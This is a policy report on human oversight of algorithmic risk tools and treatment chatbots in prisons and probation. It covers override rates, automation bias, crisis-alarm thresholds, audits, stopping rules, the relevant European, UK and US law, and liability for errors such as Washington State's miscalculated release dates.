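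About 545 people returned, and the tool missed about 460 of them. If validators had overridden 5% of the 1,881 assessments, and each of those 94 overrides had caught someone who later returned, the prisons would still have missed about 366. The 95% estimate may not describe these assessments, but reviewers who rarely disagree with the tool could not have made up for errors on this scale.

The share of reoffenders that a tool misses depends on which offence it predicts and which risk levels count as a warning. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2014 official report on an earlier version of RisCanvi, in which both medium and high risk counted as warnings. The tool identified 77% of the people who reoffended, but 82% of its warnings were wrong.

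#### What a low override rate can hide

The validators may have agreed with RisCanvi because they reached the same view independently, or because they stopped checking. Martínez Cristóbal, a Spanish legal scholar, argues that automation bias leads professionals to disregard their own judgement when they use RisCanvi or VioGén, a police tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence.

Staff may also override a system without recording any disagreement. For *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) held focus groups that included professionals from Catalonia's justice department. Some said they would compensate for a high rating on one factor by lowering another, to reach the final score they thought appropriate. They would in effect have overridden the software, but the record would show that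 they agreed with it.

A high override rate is also hard to interpret. A federal judge found that judges in Harris County, Texas, had departed from pretrial staff's release recommendations up to 66% of the time, according to *Judging Risk*, a law review article. An appeal court agreed that the county's bail decisions were arbitrary in practice. An agency needs to know why staff agree or disagree with the system before it can set a sensible target for how often they override it.

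#### How advice changes judgement

Experiments can test this more directly, because researchers know the right answer. Portela and colleagues asked people to estimate the chance that released prisoners would return to prison, then showed some of them an algorithm's estimate and let them revise their own. People tended to move their estimates towards the algorithm's. In one round, accuracy on the pairing measure described earlier rose from 58% to 67% among people who saw the algorithm's estimate as a percentage, but a small control group that never saw it reached 65%. The researchers suggest that people who expected help may have put less effort into their first answer. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they only justify looking for the same effect in a working service.

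Experience partly protects people from following a system's mistakes. In a German experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists assessed breast scans alongside suggestions that they believed came from AI. The most experienced gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Assessing scans is different from talking with prisoners, but these results are a reason not to assume that a senior officer who signs off on a system's decisions will catch most of its errors.

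Staff may also follow advice because it protects them from blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases decided with and without an algorithm's recommendation. When the algorithm recommended leniency, lenient decisions rose by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. One likely reason is that judges who follow a recommendation can cite it if the case goes badly. If an agency investigates only the overrides that go wrong, its staff will learn that agreeing with the system is safer.

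#### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. The policies relied on people to spot bad outputs, but he found that the research mostly contradicted the assumption that they could. In his view, such policies give false reassurance, help governments justify tools they should not use, and let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to front-line staff. He wants agencies to show, before adopting a tool, that it is suitable for the task and that the proposed oversight works.

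RisCanvi is a good example of what worries him. Catalan officials could truthfully say that professionals make the final decision, but this did not make the predictions accurate. A better tool might help more than better supervision of the old one. Singh and Castillo built simple scoring models from a much larger set of records, and their preferred method missed 31% of the people who returned to prison, compared with 84% for RisCanvi. It also wrongly flagged 28% of those who did not return, compared with 5% for RisCanvi. For the 2019 releases, this means about 290 fewer missed returns and about 300 more people wrongly flagged. Nobody has yet tested the new method with staff, and an agency would have to decide whether identifying more of the people who return justifies wrongly flagging more of those who don't.

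Green's argument does not show that oversight always fails. The staff who monitored Therabot corrected some of its inappropriate replies, but they were looking for particular problems in a small trial. An agency that wants to rely on oversight should give its reviewers a similarly manageable task, then test whether they catch errors.

### A working procedure

San Luis Obispo County Probation Department in California uses a tool from the same family as Ontario's. Under its *LS/CMI General/Override Procedure* (2019), an officer who disagrees with a risk level emails a supervisor with the reasons and a proposed level. The supervisor either approves the change and records it with the supporting facts, or explains the refusal. Accepted grounds include threats to a victim who still lives with the offender, and information from police or treatment providers. An officer can cite an especially serious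 offence, but not a whole category such as sexual offences. The department also allows temporary overrides of up to 90 days.

The procedure sets no deadline for the supervisor's answer and does not require anyone to check later whether overrides were right. An agency that adopts a similar procedure for automated treatment should add both requirements.

#### Who may override, and on what grounds

The person who proposes an override should have met the participant, because staff mainly add knowledge that the system doesn't have. A supervisor should approve changes in either direction. But an officer who learns of an immediate danger should be able to act alone and get approval the next day.

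The form should list the facts the system used, with a space for the officer to enter the important fact that is missing or wrong. This makes it harder to count the same fact twice. Suppose an officer wants to raise the level of the man convicted of assault. "History of violence, poor attitude" is a weak reason, because the score already includes his record. "His sister told me on Monday that he has moved in with the man he was convicted alongside" is much better, because a supervisor can check it and the score does not include it.

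Staff should be allowed to lower a participant's risk level because he has made progress in treatment. Singh and Castillo note that RisCanvi does not guarantee that a prisoner's rehabilitation will lower his score. A participant who has done what the agency asked should not have to wait for a new version of the software before his level can be lowered.

Staff should not raise a person's level because the case takes more work. Some US federal officers cited electronic monitoring or collecting fines as reasons, but these tasks take up an officer's time and do not mean that the person is more dangerous. An agency can record the extra work separately.

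The agency should also log any change staff make to a participant's answers or ratings after seeing the result. Staff will often be correcting an honest mistake, but if they regularly adjust ratings until the score looks right, the agency needs to find out what the tool is getting wrong. Cohen and colleagues point out that officers who can't override a tool openly may manipulate its scores instead, which is the best argument against banning overrides.

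#### How quickly, and what happens by default

An agency has to decide what happens when nobody responds, because on a busy day this default will make the decision. These are suggested limits for three kinds of output:

| Output | Who can overrule it | Time limit | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended programme place | An officer who has met the participant, with a supervisor's approval | 5 working days | His current arrangements continue |
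| Draft progress summary | The facilitator, including at the participant's request | Before anyone else reads it | It remains a draft |
| Crisis alert | The duty officer, after speaking to the participant | 15 minutes | The system calls the next officer on duty |

A time limit also has to leave staff enough time to think. An officer who approves 40 summaries in 20 minutes has spent an average of 30 seconds on each. The agency should record how long reviews take and treat very fast approvals as a sign that it has given staff too much to review.

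When staff override a system's output, anyone who can see the original score should also see the override and the reasons for it. Singh and Castillo cite reports that prosecutors in Catalonia opposed prisoners' release on the basis of high RisCanvi scores that staff had already lowered, with reasons. The original score should still be kept, because a man whose level staff have raised may want to show his lawyer the lower one.

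### Setting a crisis alarm

Overruling a crisis alert is more dangerous than overruling a programme recommendation, because the officer may have only minutes to decide whether a participant is safe. How well officers judge this depends partly on how many alerts they receive.

Suppose 10 of 5,000 chatbot sessions with participants involve a real crisis. The alarm detects 90% of crises (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 98% of the other sessions (its specificity). It will find 9 crises and miss 1. It will also go off in 2% of the 4,990 sessions without a crisis, which is about 100 false alarms. Only about 1 alert in 12 will be real, despite the high sensitivity and specificity.

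Suppliers can usually change how much evidence triggers the alarm. In the invented settings below, a lower threshold finds every crisis but produces about five times as many false alarms.

| Threshold | Sensitivity and specificity | Crises found | Crises missed | False alarms | Staff time at 10 minutes per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% and 99.5% | 7 | 3 | 25 | 5 hours |
| Middle | 90% and 98% | 9 | 1 | 100 | 18 hours |
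| Low | 100% and 90% | 10 | 0 | 499 | 85 hours |

The Kentucky jail that piloted ViaChat would reach 5,000 sessions in about five days. At the middle threshold, staff there would spend three to four hours a day on alerts. At the low threshold, they would spend 17 hours a day, so at least two officers would have to work full shifts on alerts alone.

The low threshold looks safest only if staff respond equally well at every threshold. If they recognised 95% of the real crises among the alerts at the middle threshold, they would help 8 or 9 of the 10 people. If the many false alarms at the low threshold led them to dismiss 3 in every 10 real crises, they would help only 7. An agency should therefore test the alarm together with the staff who respond to it.

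It may be better to respond differently to strong and weak signals. An officer could go at once to the 32 participants whose messages pass the high threshold. A nurse could spend three minutes reading each of the other 77 conversations, which pass only the middle threshold, and call an officer where needed. The work would take about 9 hours instead of 18. If the nurse recognised both real crises in those 77 conversations, staff would still find 9 of the 10 crises, although those two people would wait longer for help.

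The results also depend on who uses the chatbot. If 50 of the 5,000 sessions involved a crisis, as they might in a mental health unit, the same alarm at the middle threshold would find 45, miss 5 and raise 99 false alarms, so about 1 alert in 3 would be real. An agency should therefore not assume that a supplier's results from one setting will hold in another.

Staff will notice false alarms but not any crisis the alarm missed, because it would be among the 4,891 sessions without an alert. A random sample of those sessions would probably not include it, so the agency should measure sensitivity by running test messages through the alarm. After every incident of self-harm, it should also check whether the person had used the chatbot and whether the alarm had gone off.

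### Checking the outputs that staff accept

Random audits work better for errors that are more common than crises. Suppose a system makes 2,000 programme recommendations a month and staff accept 1,950. Each month, the agency picks 100 of the accepted recommendations at random and asks an experienced colleague to decide those cases without seeing what the system recommended. If the colleague decides 8 of them differently, about 156 of the 1,950 are open to question, roughly three times the 50 that staff overrode. With a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be from about 80 to 290.

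Some of this disagreement will reflect ordinary differences in judgment between careful people. The agency can measure these differences by having two colleagues decide some cases independently, without the software. It can also test whether reviewers catch errors by planting some in practice cases that affect nobody. If reviewers accept 18 of 20 plainly wrong recommendations, their approval is not a safeguard, and the agency should change the review task before blaming them.

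Software can help choose further cases for review. Singh and Castillo compared the predictions of 78 models that were about equally accurate. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people, and most of the differences were in borderline cases. A service could send such cases to its most experienced staff. It would still need to audit a random sample of the others, because models that give the same prediction can all be wrong.

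Tracking whether overrides prove right is harder. An officer who assesses 60 people a year and overrides as often as staff in Ontario will make about nine overrides a year, too few to show whether he is one of the minority who improve on the tool. The agency can learn more by pooling overrides from all its officers and grouping them by the reason given. Suppose staff raised some people's levels because of "new contact with accomplices". If those people reoffend more than others with the same original score, the tool should probably include that contact as a factor. If they don't, either the contact was a poor reason to raise their levels or closer supervision worked.

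A lottery could distinguish between these explanations. When an agency has too few staff to grant every request for closer supervision, it could grant the urgent ones and draw lots for the rest. It would need about 770 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in rearrests from 62% to 55%, which is roughly the unadjusted difference between the groups in Georgia. A large service could reach that number within a few years, and smaller ones could pool their cases.

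### When to stop

An agency should write its stopping rules before the system goes live, while nobody yet has a failure to explain. These would be reasonable for a programme that uses a chatbot:

- **Missed danger:** Suspend the chatbot if it encourages self-harm or violence, or if a technical fault stops an alert from reaching staff.
- **Slow responses:** Stop new enrolments if staff answer fewer than 95% of crisis alerts on time in any week.
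- **Bad recommendations:** Stop acting on programme recommendations if audit disagreements reach 16 in 100 in any month.
- **Unequal errors:** Stop using the score for any group whose levels staff keep correcting in the same direction, until analysts have found out why.

The limit of 16 is based on a normal rate of 8 disagreements in 100. At that rate, chance alone would produce 16 or more in fewer than one month in a hundred. If the true rate doubled, the audit would reach the limit in about half of all months, so the agency would probably notice within two or three months. A limit of 10 would catch problems sooner but would also halt a sound system several times a year.

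Any duty manager should be able to suspend the software immediately. Someone who neither runs the programme nor works for the supplier should decide whether to restart it, because people with a stake in the Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme argued over its results for a long time.

Stopping the system also has drawbacks, because some participants will have no other treatment. The agency should suspend only the faulty part where it can. If the alarm fails, participants can continue with fixed lessons on paper while staff talk to anyone whose recent messages gave cause for concern. Nobody should lose credit towards release because the agency switched off the course.

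## Meeting the legal requirements for human decisions

An agency chooses its own audits and stopping rules, but the law sets some requirements for human involvement. Three cases help show how far those requirements extend. In the first, a chatbot leads the man convicted of assault through a session on problem solving, with no facilitator present. In the second, software later removes him from the programme because he has missed sessions and his ratings have not improved. In the third, software compares participants' reoffending with that of similar people and reports that the programme works, and no analyst checks the result.

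The rules come from a Council of Europe recommendation, the EU's AI Act, an EU directive on personal data in criminal justice, a recent UK act and a handful of US state laws. This was the position in December 2026:

| Rules | Chatbot leads a session | Software removes a participant | Software reports that a programme works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe (not binding) | Acceptable alongside regular meetings with staff | A professional should decide | Independent evaluators should check AI tools |
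| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk if it also assesses him in certain ways | High-risk if it assesses his reoffending risk or personality | Probably not high-risk |
| Directive 2016/680 | No bar on the session itself | Prohibited unless national law authorises it with safeguards | No bar |
| UK law | No bar on the session itself | Allowed with safeguards, but restricted for sensitive data | No bar |
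| US law | Restricted in some states, with unclear reach into prisons | Few federal limits unless he loses earned credits | No known bar |

### The Council of Europe's recommendation

The most specific rules are in the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2024). The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states including the UK, is separate from the European Union. Its ministers adopted the text, which has 30 numbered principles, on 9 October 2024.

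The Council of Europe asks governments to "be guided" by the recommendation's principles in their laws, policies and practice, but the recommendation is not binding. Wahl (2024), in *Council of Europe Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence in Prisons and Probation*, contrasts it with the Council's Framework Convention on AI, a legally binding general treaty. A prisoner cannot win a case merely by showing that the prison ignored the recommendation, although a court may use such texts to interpret rights that bind the state.

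#### Assisting staff without replacing them

Under the recommendation, prisons and probation services should use AI only if it contributes to rehabilitation, assists staff instead of replacing them, and helps the justice system carry out sentences and reduce reoffending. AI may help personalise treatment, but it should not replace regular face-to-face contact between professionals and offenders.

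The text does not define "regular" or set a number of hours. In *Guidelines for the safe and ethical implementation of AI in prisons*, a Justice Trends interview from before the text's adoption, the drafting committee's secretary, Ilina Taneva, named opening doors and distributing food as examples of tasks the drafters were willing to automate. A session about why a man hit someone is very different from either task.

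The Council of Europe's draft *Explanatory Report to Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)XX of the Committee of Ministers* (2024) is stricter than the recommendation itself. It accepts AI methods within programmes and individual therapy, but says no rehabilitative work should rest on AI alone, "without human in the process". It also says that a staff shortage is not a sufficient reason to replace human contact, which directly challenges agencies that buy digital treatment because they cannot recruit facilitators.

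The chatbot session is therefore acceptable if the man also meets a facilitator regularly and the facilitator follows up on what he practised. A whole course without staff would not be acceptable, at least under the draft. A man on a waiting list who sees nobody is a harder case. A supplier could argue that the chatbot replaces no human contact because he has none. This fits the recommendation's wording, but the draft's rule against treatment by AI alone has no exception for waiting lists. An agency could satisfy both the recommendation and the draft by giving him the chatbot and a short monthly meeting with a member of staff.

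The recommendation was also written with older technology in mind. The draft report describes chatbots in health care as giving preliminary information and advice, and leaves open whether prisons could use them for rehabilitation. The recommendation calls for regular revision, and chatbots that provide treatment would be a good reason to revise it.

#### Who decides, and who hears the complaint

The recommendation is clearest about decisions that follow from risk assessment. These "should not be automated", and suitably designated professionals should take them. If software removes the man because his predicted risk has risen, the agency has breached this principle.

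Removal for missed sessions is less clear, because attendance is not a risk assessment. But another principle allows software to raise automatic alerts about non-compliance, while leaving final responsibility with professionals. The software may therefore alert a facilitator that the man has missed three sessions, but the facilitator should decide whether he keeps his place.

When a decision based on AI affects someone's human rights, the agency should also provide human review and an effective way to complain. The Council of Europe's draft report extends the review to decisions that AI only informs, and recommends giving people meaningful information about AI's role. This matters because many agencies will have a manager sign every removal. Under the draft, the person removed could still ask for a human review of the software's reasons after a manager has signed.

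#### Independent evaluators

Independent and competent evaluators should check AI tools regularly, including for unintended effects. The initial budget should include the cost of these checks.

A supplier's own report that its chatbot works does not meet this standard, however good the statistics are. When people deliver the programme and software only measures the results, the evaluators should check the software, but no principle requires a person to decide whether the programme reduced reoffending.

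#### Evidence of use

Governments and professional bodies have translated, discussed and cited the recommendation, but no agency is publicly known to have changed or withdrawn a tool because of it. Latvia's State Language Centre, for example, published an official translation, *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2025).

Panellists at a webinar for European prison services advised each service to start by writing an AI policy that follows the Council of Europe recommendation, then adapt the policy to local needs. EuroPris' *The Implementation of the Council of Europe Recommendations*, which reports the discussion, notes that readiness for AI varies widely between countries. The panellists also acknowledged that experts had drafted most of the recommendation, and suggested revisiting it with comments from civil society. People who have been through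 treatment would be well placed to explain what "regular" contact should mean.

The Confederation of European Probation (CEP, 2026) presented its own practice recommendations on AI at a technology meeting in April 2026. About half of the participants polled there were already using AI in probation, including for rehabilitation or programme work. The share across probation is probably lower, because people who attend a meeting on technology are more likely than most to use it. Participants agreed that AI should never replace human judgement or meaningful human contact. This is close to the Council of Europe's position, but CEP's account of the meeting does not mention the Council's recommendation, so the similarity is weak evidence of the recommendation's influence.

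In July 2026, McClory-Tiarks and colleagues proposed an AI checklist for probation in England and Wales. It would adapt one that police chiefs issued in 2025 and take account of the recommendation. Staff would have to complete the checklist before adopting any AI tool, and the service would publish it. It would also provide for withdrawing tools that cause harm. Making the checklist mandatory would give the recommendation practical force that it lacks on its own.

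### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law in the European Union and imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Whether a system used in prisons or probation is high-risk depends mainly on what its supplier intends it to do. The best guide to this classification is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May. No final version is publicly known.

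#### Whether treatment software is high-risk

The draft treats prisons and probation services as law enforcement authorities when they carry out criminal penalties. This does not make all their software high-risk, because the Act lists particular uses. The law enforcement uses include assessing a person's risk of reoffending, personality traits or past criminal behaviour, but not delivering treatment.

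A chatbot that only teaches problem solving would therefore probably fall outside this part of the list, but it would probably be covered if it also rated the man's impulsiveness or estimated his risk. One of the European Commission's examples of a high-risk system evaluates someone's behaviour and progress during a sentence to inform a decision on conditional release. Treatment software that turned his exercises into a progress rating for a parole board would closely resemble this example.

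Suppliers cannot easily avoid the classification by splitting a product into parts. If a chatbot passes ratings to a second program, which recommends removal, the draft treats the two as a single system. Adding a human approver does not change the classification either, because the system's purpose stays the same.

The draft exempts some supporting software from the high-risk category, such as a tool that checks whether a probation officer has filled in every field of a risk form, or one that collects and sorts old records for an officer to read. But a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles individuals, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics from their data.

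Treatment software could also be high-risk for other reasons. A voice chatbot that inferred anger from the man's tone could count as emotion recognition. Software intended to treat depression might be a medical device, which can bring it under a separate part of the Act.

The Act also doesn't cover simple rules. Its definition of AI covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only executes rules people wrote. Software that removes anyone from treatment after three missed sessions would probably not be AI under the Act, though it could harm a participant as much as a sophisticated model could. An agency using such software must look to the law on automated decisions instead.

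A separate provision bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The European Commission's draft does not apply this ban to its examples of reoffending scores for convicted people, because the conviction is a verifiable fact linking the person to a crime.

#### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. A related article requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

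Article 14 requires human oversight to be possible and effective, but it does not require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. An agency could comply by having trained staff monitor the removal software and reverse its mistakes, unless another law reserves the decision for a person. Research on overrides suggests that it is harder to prove oversight is effective than to show that someone signed off.

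#### When the rules apply

The EU has postponed most of these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. Rules for high-risk uses such as reoffending assessment now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

Systems already in service on the starting date are exempt until their design changes significantly. But if a system is intended for public authorities, suppliers and agencies must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A prison that starts using a risk tool in November 2027 could therefore have up to 32 months longer to comply than one that starts a month later. The extra time may be shorter for a chatbot, because replacing its language model could count as a significant change. An agency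 can avoid this delay by writing the Article 14 requirements into any contract it signs now.

The Act's transparency rules already apply to the chatbot session. The law firm Cobalt notes that the postponement did not affect these rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026. Suppliers must design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The rules do not entitle the man to talk to a person instead.

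### Automated decisions under Directive 2016/680

Directive 2016/680 governs how police, prisons and similar bodies in the EU use personal data to prevent crime or carry out penalties. Article 11 covers decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. Member states must prohibit these decisions unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including the right to human intervention.

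The article applies whether or not the software counts as AI, so it covers the three-absences rule as well as a machine-learning model. Removal from a programme would usually be significant if the man needed the programme to show progress to a parole board. An agency that let software remove him automatically would have to identify the national law that permits it and give him a way to reach a person.

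His consent would not be enough, because Article 11 has no exception for it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers most other uses of personal data in the EU, allows some automated decisions with a person's explicit consent. Article 11's stricter rule suits prisons. The Council of Europe's draft report describes consent as generally unsuitable as a legal basis there because the agency has so much power over the person.

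The chatbot's replies are not decisions of this kind, because a poor answer about handling an insult does not change the man's legal position. But the session may end with such a decision. If the chatbot records that he failed to engage, and he automatically loses credit towards release as a result, Article 11 applies to the loss of credit. The agency can leave the conversation automated and still have a person decide what goes on his record.

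Some prison treatment may fall under the GDPR instead, for example when a separate health service provides it for medical reasons. An agency should determine which law applies before it buys the software, because the two laws have different exceptions.

### When a person approves everything

Most agencies will have someone approve the software's recommendations, and will want to know whether the rules on automated decisions still apply. The leading case comes from consumer credit. SCHUFA, a German company, calculated scores that predicted whether people would repay loans. A bank refused a woman credit after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

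The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank did not have one to give her.

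Under the judgment, a prison manager's signature may not be enough to meet the requirement for a human decision. If the manager removes nearly everyone the software flags, and does so because of the flag, a court could treat the flag as the decision.

SCHUFA concerned the GDPR, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to Article 11 of the directive, though the wording is similar. The case also involved two organisations, so it fits best when an outside supplier calculates the score and keeps the method secret. A prison that runs its own software can explain the result itself, so the gap in legal protection that worried the court is smaller.

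A high rate of agreement with the software does not by itself show whether decisions are automated. Suppose two managers each receive 200 recommendations for removal in a year and approve 196. One signs a list every Friday. The other meets each participant, checks why he missed sessions, and can keep him on the programme without asking anyone's permission. The first manager's decisions are in substance automated, but the second's probably are not, since he might have reached the same conclusions without the software.

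European data protection authorities use a similar test in their guidance on the GDPR. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant information. To show this, an agency should keep a short record of what the reviewer looked at beyond the software's output. For the Friday list, this record would be empty, which would show that the reviewer had looked at nothing else.

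### The UK's 2025 act

The EU's AI Act and directive do not govern HMPPS, and UK courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but need not follow it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the UK's own rules on automated decisions from 5 February 2026. Before then, a body such as HMPPS could use software alone to make a significant decision about someone when carrying out a sentence only if a law required or authorised it. Now it can generally do so without such a law, if it provides safeguards.

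A decision is solely automated under the act if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The definition should cover decisions that a manager approves by signing the Friday list.

If software alone removes the man from the group, the agency must tell him about the decision and let him put his case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It can withhold these safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting public security, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as is reasonably practicable. UK data protection law therefore now lets the software act before a person does, provided a person is available afterwards. This protects the man less than the Council of Europe recommends,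 because he may lose his place in the group while he waits for a person to review the decision.

The act is stricter about sensitive data, which includes information about health and sex life but not, in this part of the law, criminal convictions. Software alone may not make a significant decision based even partly on sensitive data, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law requires or authorises the decision. HMPPS could therefore automate removal for missed sessions more easily than removal for answers about drug dependence or sexual interests. Many programmes ask about both, so an agency would have to keep these answers out of the software that decides.

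Since 19 June 2026, an organisation has also had to give people a way to complain about how it uses their personal data. The man could complain this way if the software relied on a false attendance record. Public bodies also have an ordinary duty to act fairly, so a removal that meets the data protection rules could still be unlawful.

### State laws in the United States

US states have concentrated on chatbots that offer therapy, and Illinois has gone furthest. Its 2025 act allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy to the public. They may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions, or produce treatment plans without their review. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation.

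The act does not mention or exempt prisons, and there is no publicly known court decision on whether it applies to them. It most clearly applies to licensed staff. A licensed psychologist in an Illinois prison would risk breaking the law by handing a therapy session to a chatbot, because the limits on licensed professionals do not depend on where they work. It is less clear whether the act covers a chatbot that a prison buys directly, because a court might decide that prisoners are not "the public".

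It is also unclear whether an offending behaviour programme counts as therapy under the act, which covers services that treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. Addiction treatment clearly qualifies. A lesson on solving problems without violence might count as education, and the act exempts self-help and educational materials that are not presented as therapy. A prison that described the same chatbot as "treatment" to a court and "education" to a regulator would have trouble defending both descriptions.

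Other states have taken different approaches:

- **Nevada** has since July 2025 barred suppliers from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care, and has restricted its use by licensed providers in direct care.
- **Utah** allows mental health chatbots, but requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits advertising and the sale of users' data.
- **California** has since January 2026 required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. A companion chatbot is one that can sustain a humanlike relationship with its user. A separate law stops AI products from implying that they hold a health care licence.

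Legislators wrote these laws with patients and consumers in mind, and how far they apply in prisons is largely untested. More states considered similar bills in 2026, so a US agency should check its own state's current law.

The laws on AI therapy do not require a person to decide whether a prisoner is removed from a programme. In *Wolff v. McDonnell* (1974), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires written notice, a hearing and written reasons before a prison punishes serious misconduct by taking away time a prisoner has earned off his sentence. But in *Moody v. Daggett* (1976), it treated eligibility for rehabilitation programmes in federal prisons as a matter for officials' discretion. If software removes a prisoner from a programme, he may therefore have little federal protection unless the removal also makes him lose time he has earned off his sentence, though state law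 or the prison's own rules may give him more.

### The gap around programme evaluation

Few of these rules apply when an agency uses software to evaluate whether a programme works. Laws on automated decisions protect people against decisions about them as individuals, and an evaluation is about a group. Under the European Commission's draft, group-level analysis without personal data is not profiling. Matching does use personal data to give each person a propensity score, but nobody uses the score to make decisions about that person. The agency must still have a lawful reason to use the records and must keep them secure, but these duties protect participants' privacy and do not ensure that the evaluation's conclusion is correct.

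Software can do more harm by wrongly reporting that a national programme reduces reoffending than by wrongly removing one man from it, because thousands of people may then take a useless or harmful course. The man who is removed can ask for a review, but none of those thousands has a right to have a person re-examine the finding. A right to human review of decisions about themselves would not have helped the men who started the Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme during the dispute over its evaluation.

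An analysis that can be almost unregulated in a report can be tightly regulated when an agency uses it to decide whom to admit. Suppose the analysis shows that men under 25 with drug problems benefit least, and the agency uses this pattern to refuse them places. The European Commission regards applying a group profile to individuals as profiling, and a refusal without meaningful human involvement could also come under the laws on automated decisions.

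An agency that wants a person to judge whether its programme works will have to require this itself, for instance in its contract for the evaluation software.

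## Assigning responsibility for errors

The law may require a person to make or review a decision, but it often does not specify who is responsible when the decision is wrong. The supplier, the agency, the supervising officer, the clinician and the evaluator each control a different part of an automated programme, so responsibility depends on what went wrong.

### Five errors that matter

| Error | Who could have prevented it | Who can detect it | Who bears the harm |
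|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful treatment content | The supplier, by testing; the agency's clinicians, by checking samples | A clinician who reads transcripts | The participant and anyone he later hurts |
| Missed crisis | The supplier, which sets the alarm; the agency, which staffs the response | Often nobody, until someone is hurt | The participant or the person he threatens |
| Wrong record of completion | The supplier, whose software counts sessions; the officer who signs the record | The participant, if the record understates his work; otherwise an auditor | A participant who loses credit, or the public if he gains too much |
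| Unfair exclusion | The agency, which sets the entry rules | An evaluator who can compare groups | The people refused a place |
| False finding that a programme works | The evaluator; the agency, by commissioning an independent check | A second team with the same data | Later participants and their victims |

Errors in a participant's favour, such as a record of sessions they never attended, are likely to last longest because the participant has no reason to report them. A participant whose record omits sessions will probably complain, because they may lose credit towards release. An agency that relies on complaints will therefore find mostly the mistakes that hurt participants.

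A person can also be affected by an error without being able to recognise it. Someone who is refused a place does not know whether the software refuses people like him more often than others. The men who joined the Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme during the dispute over its results could not recognise an error either.

### What each party owes

If the software does not do what the supplier promised in its contract with the agency, the agency can claim compensation, but a participant usually cannot, because he is not a party to the contract. Suppliers also commonly cap their liability. If the cap is one year's fees of £200,000, the agency must pay the other £1.8 million of a £2 million claim.

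Clinicians have duties that a contract cannot remove. A British psychologist who left a suicidal patient to a chatbot and never read the alerts could lose her registration. Probation officers answer mainly to their employer, through its disciplinary process. Evaluators need no licence, so a careless one may face little more than a damaged reputation and the loss of the next contract.

Public law lets a participant challenge the agency's decision itself. An English court that finds his removal from a programme unlawful can cancel it and make the agency decide again, though it rarely awards money. He normally has to apply promptly and within three months, so he can lose his chance to contest a decision if the agency is slow to explain it.

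Negligence is the main route to compensation. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused his loss. A prison owes this duty to the people it holds, so a prisoner's family has a realistic claim if he kills himself after staff ignore an alert. Someone attacked by a man on probation has a much weaker claim, because English courts rarely hold public bodies liable for failing to prevent another person's crime. When an employee is negligent at work, the employer normally pays.

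In the United States, official immunity can end a claim before a court examines what went wrong. In *Martinez v. California* (1980), the family of a 15-year-old girl sued state officials for releasing a parolee who murdered her five months later. The US Supreme Court upheld a California law that protected the officials, and found the murder too remote from the parole decision for a federal civil rights claim. But states differ, and Washington's Supreme Court held in 1992 that the state could be liable for negligent supervision of dangerous parolees.

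A prisoner harmed by treatment software might find its private supplier easier to sue than the agency officials who bought it. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), the US Supreme Court denied guards at a privately run prison the immunity that public guards can claim.

### Washington State's release dates

Staff caught inappropriate replies in the Therabot trial, but for ten years no one noticed a serious error in the software that calculates release dates in Washington State.

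The fullest account is Yarmuth Wilsdon's *Investigative Report* (2016), which two former federal prosecutors wrote for the governor. In July 2002 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the Department of Corrections was wrongly denying prisoners some credit for time in jail before sentencing. The department reprogrammed its computer system to comply, but got the formula wrong for prisoners whose sentences included enhancements (extra time for factors such as carrying a weapon) and began releasing them too early.

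In December 2012 the family of an assault victim told the department that his attacker's release date looked too early. Staff recalculated it by hand and found that the attacker should serve 45 more days. A state lawyer advised that recalculating the other prisoners' dates could wait until programmers had corrected the software. The department had normally calculated dates by hand when it found such errors, but it did not do so for these prisoners.

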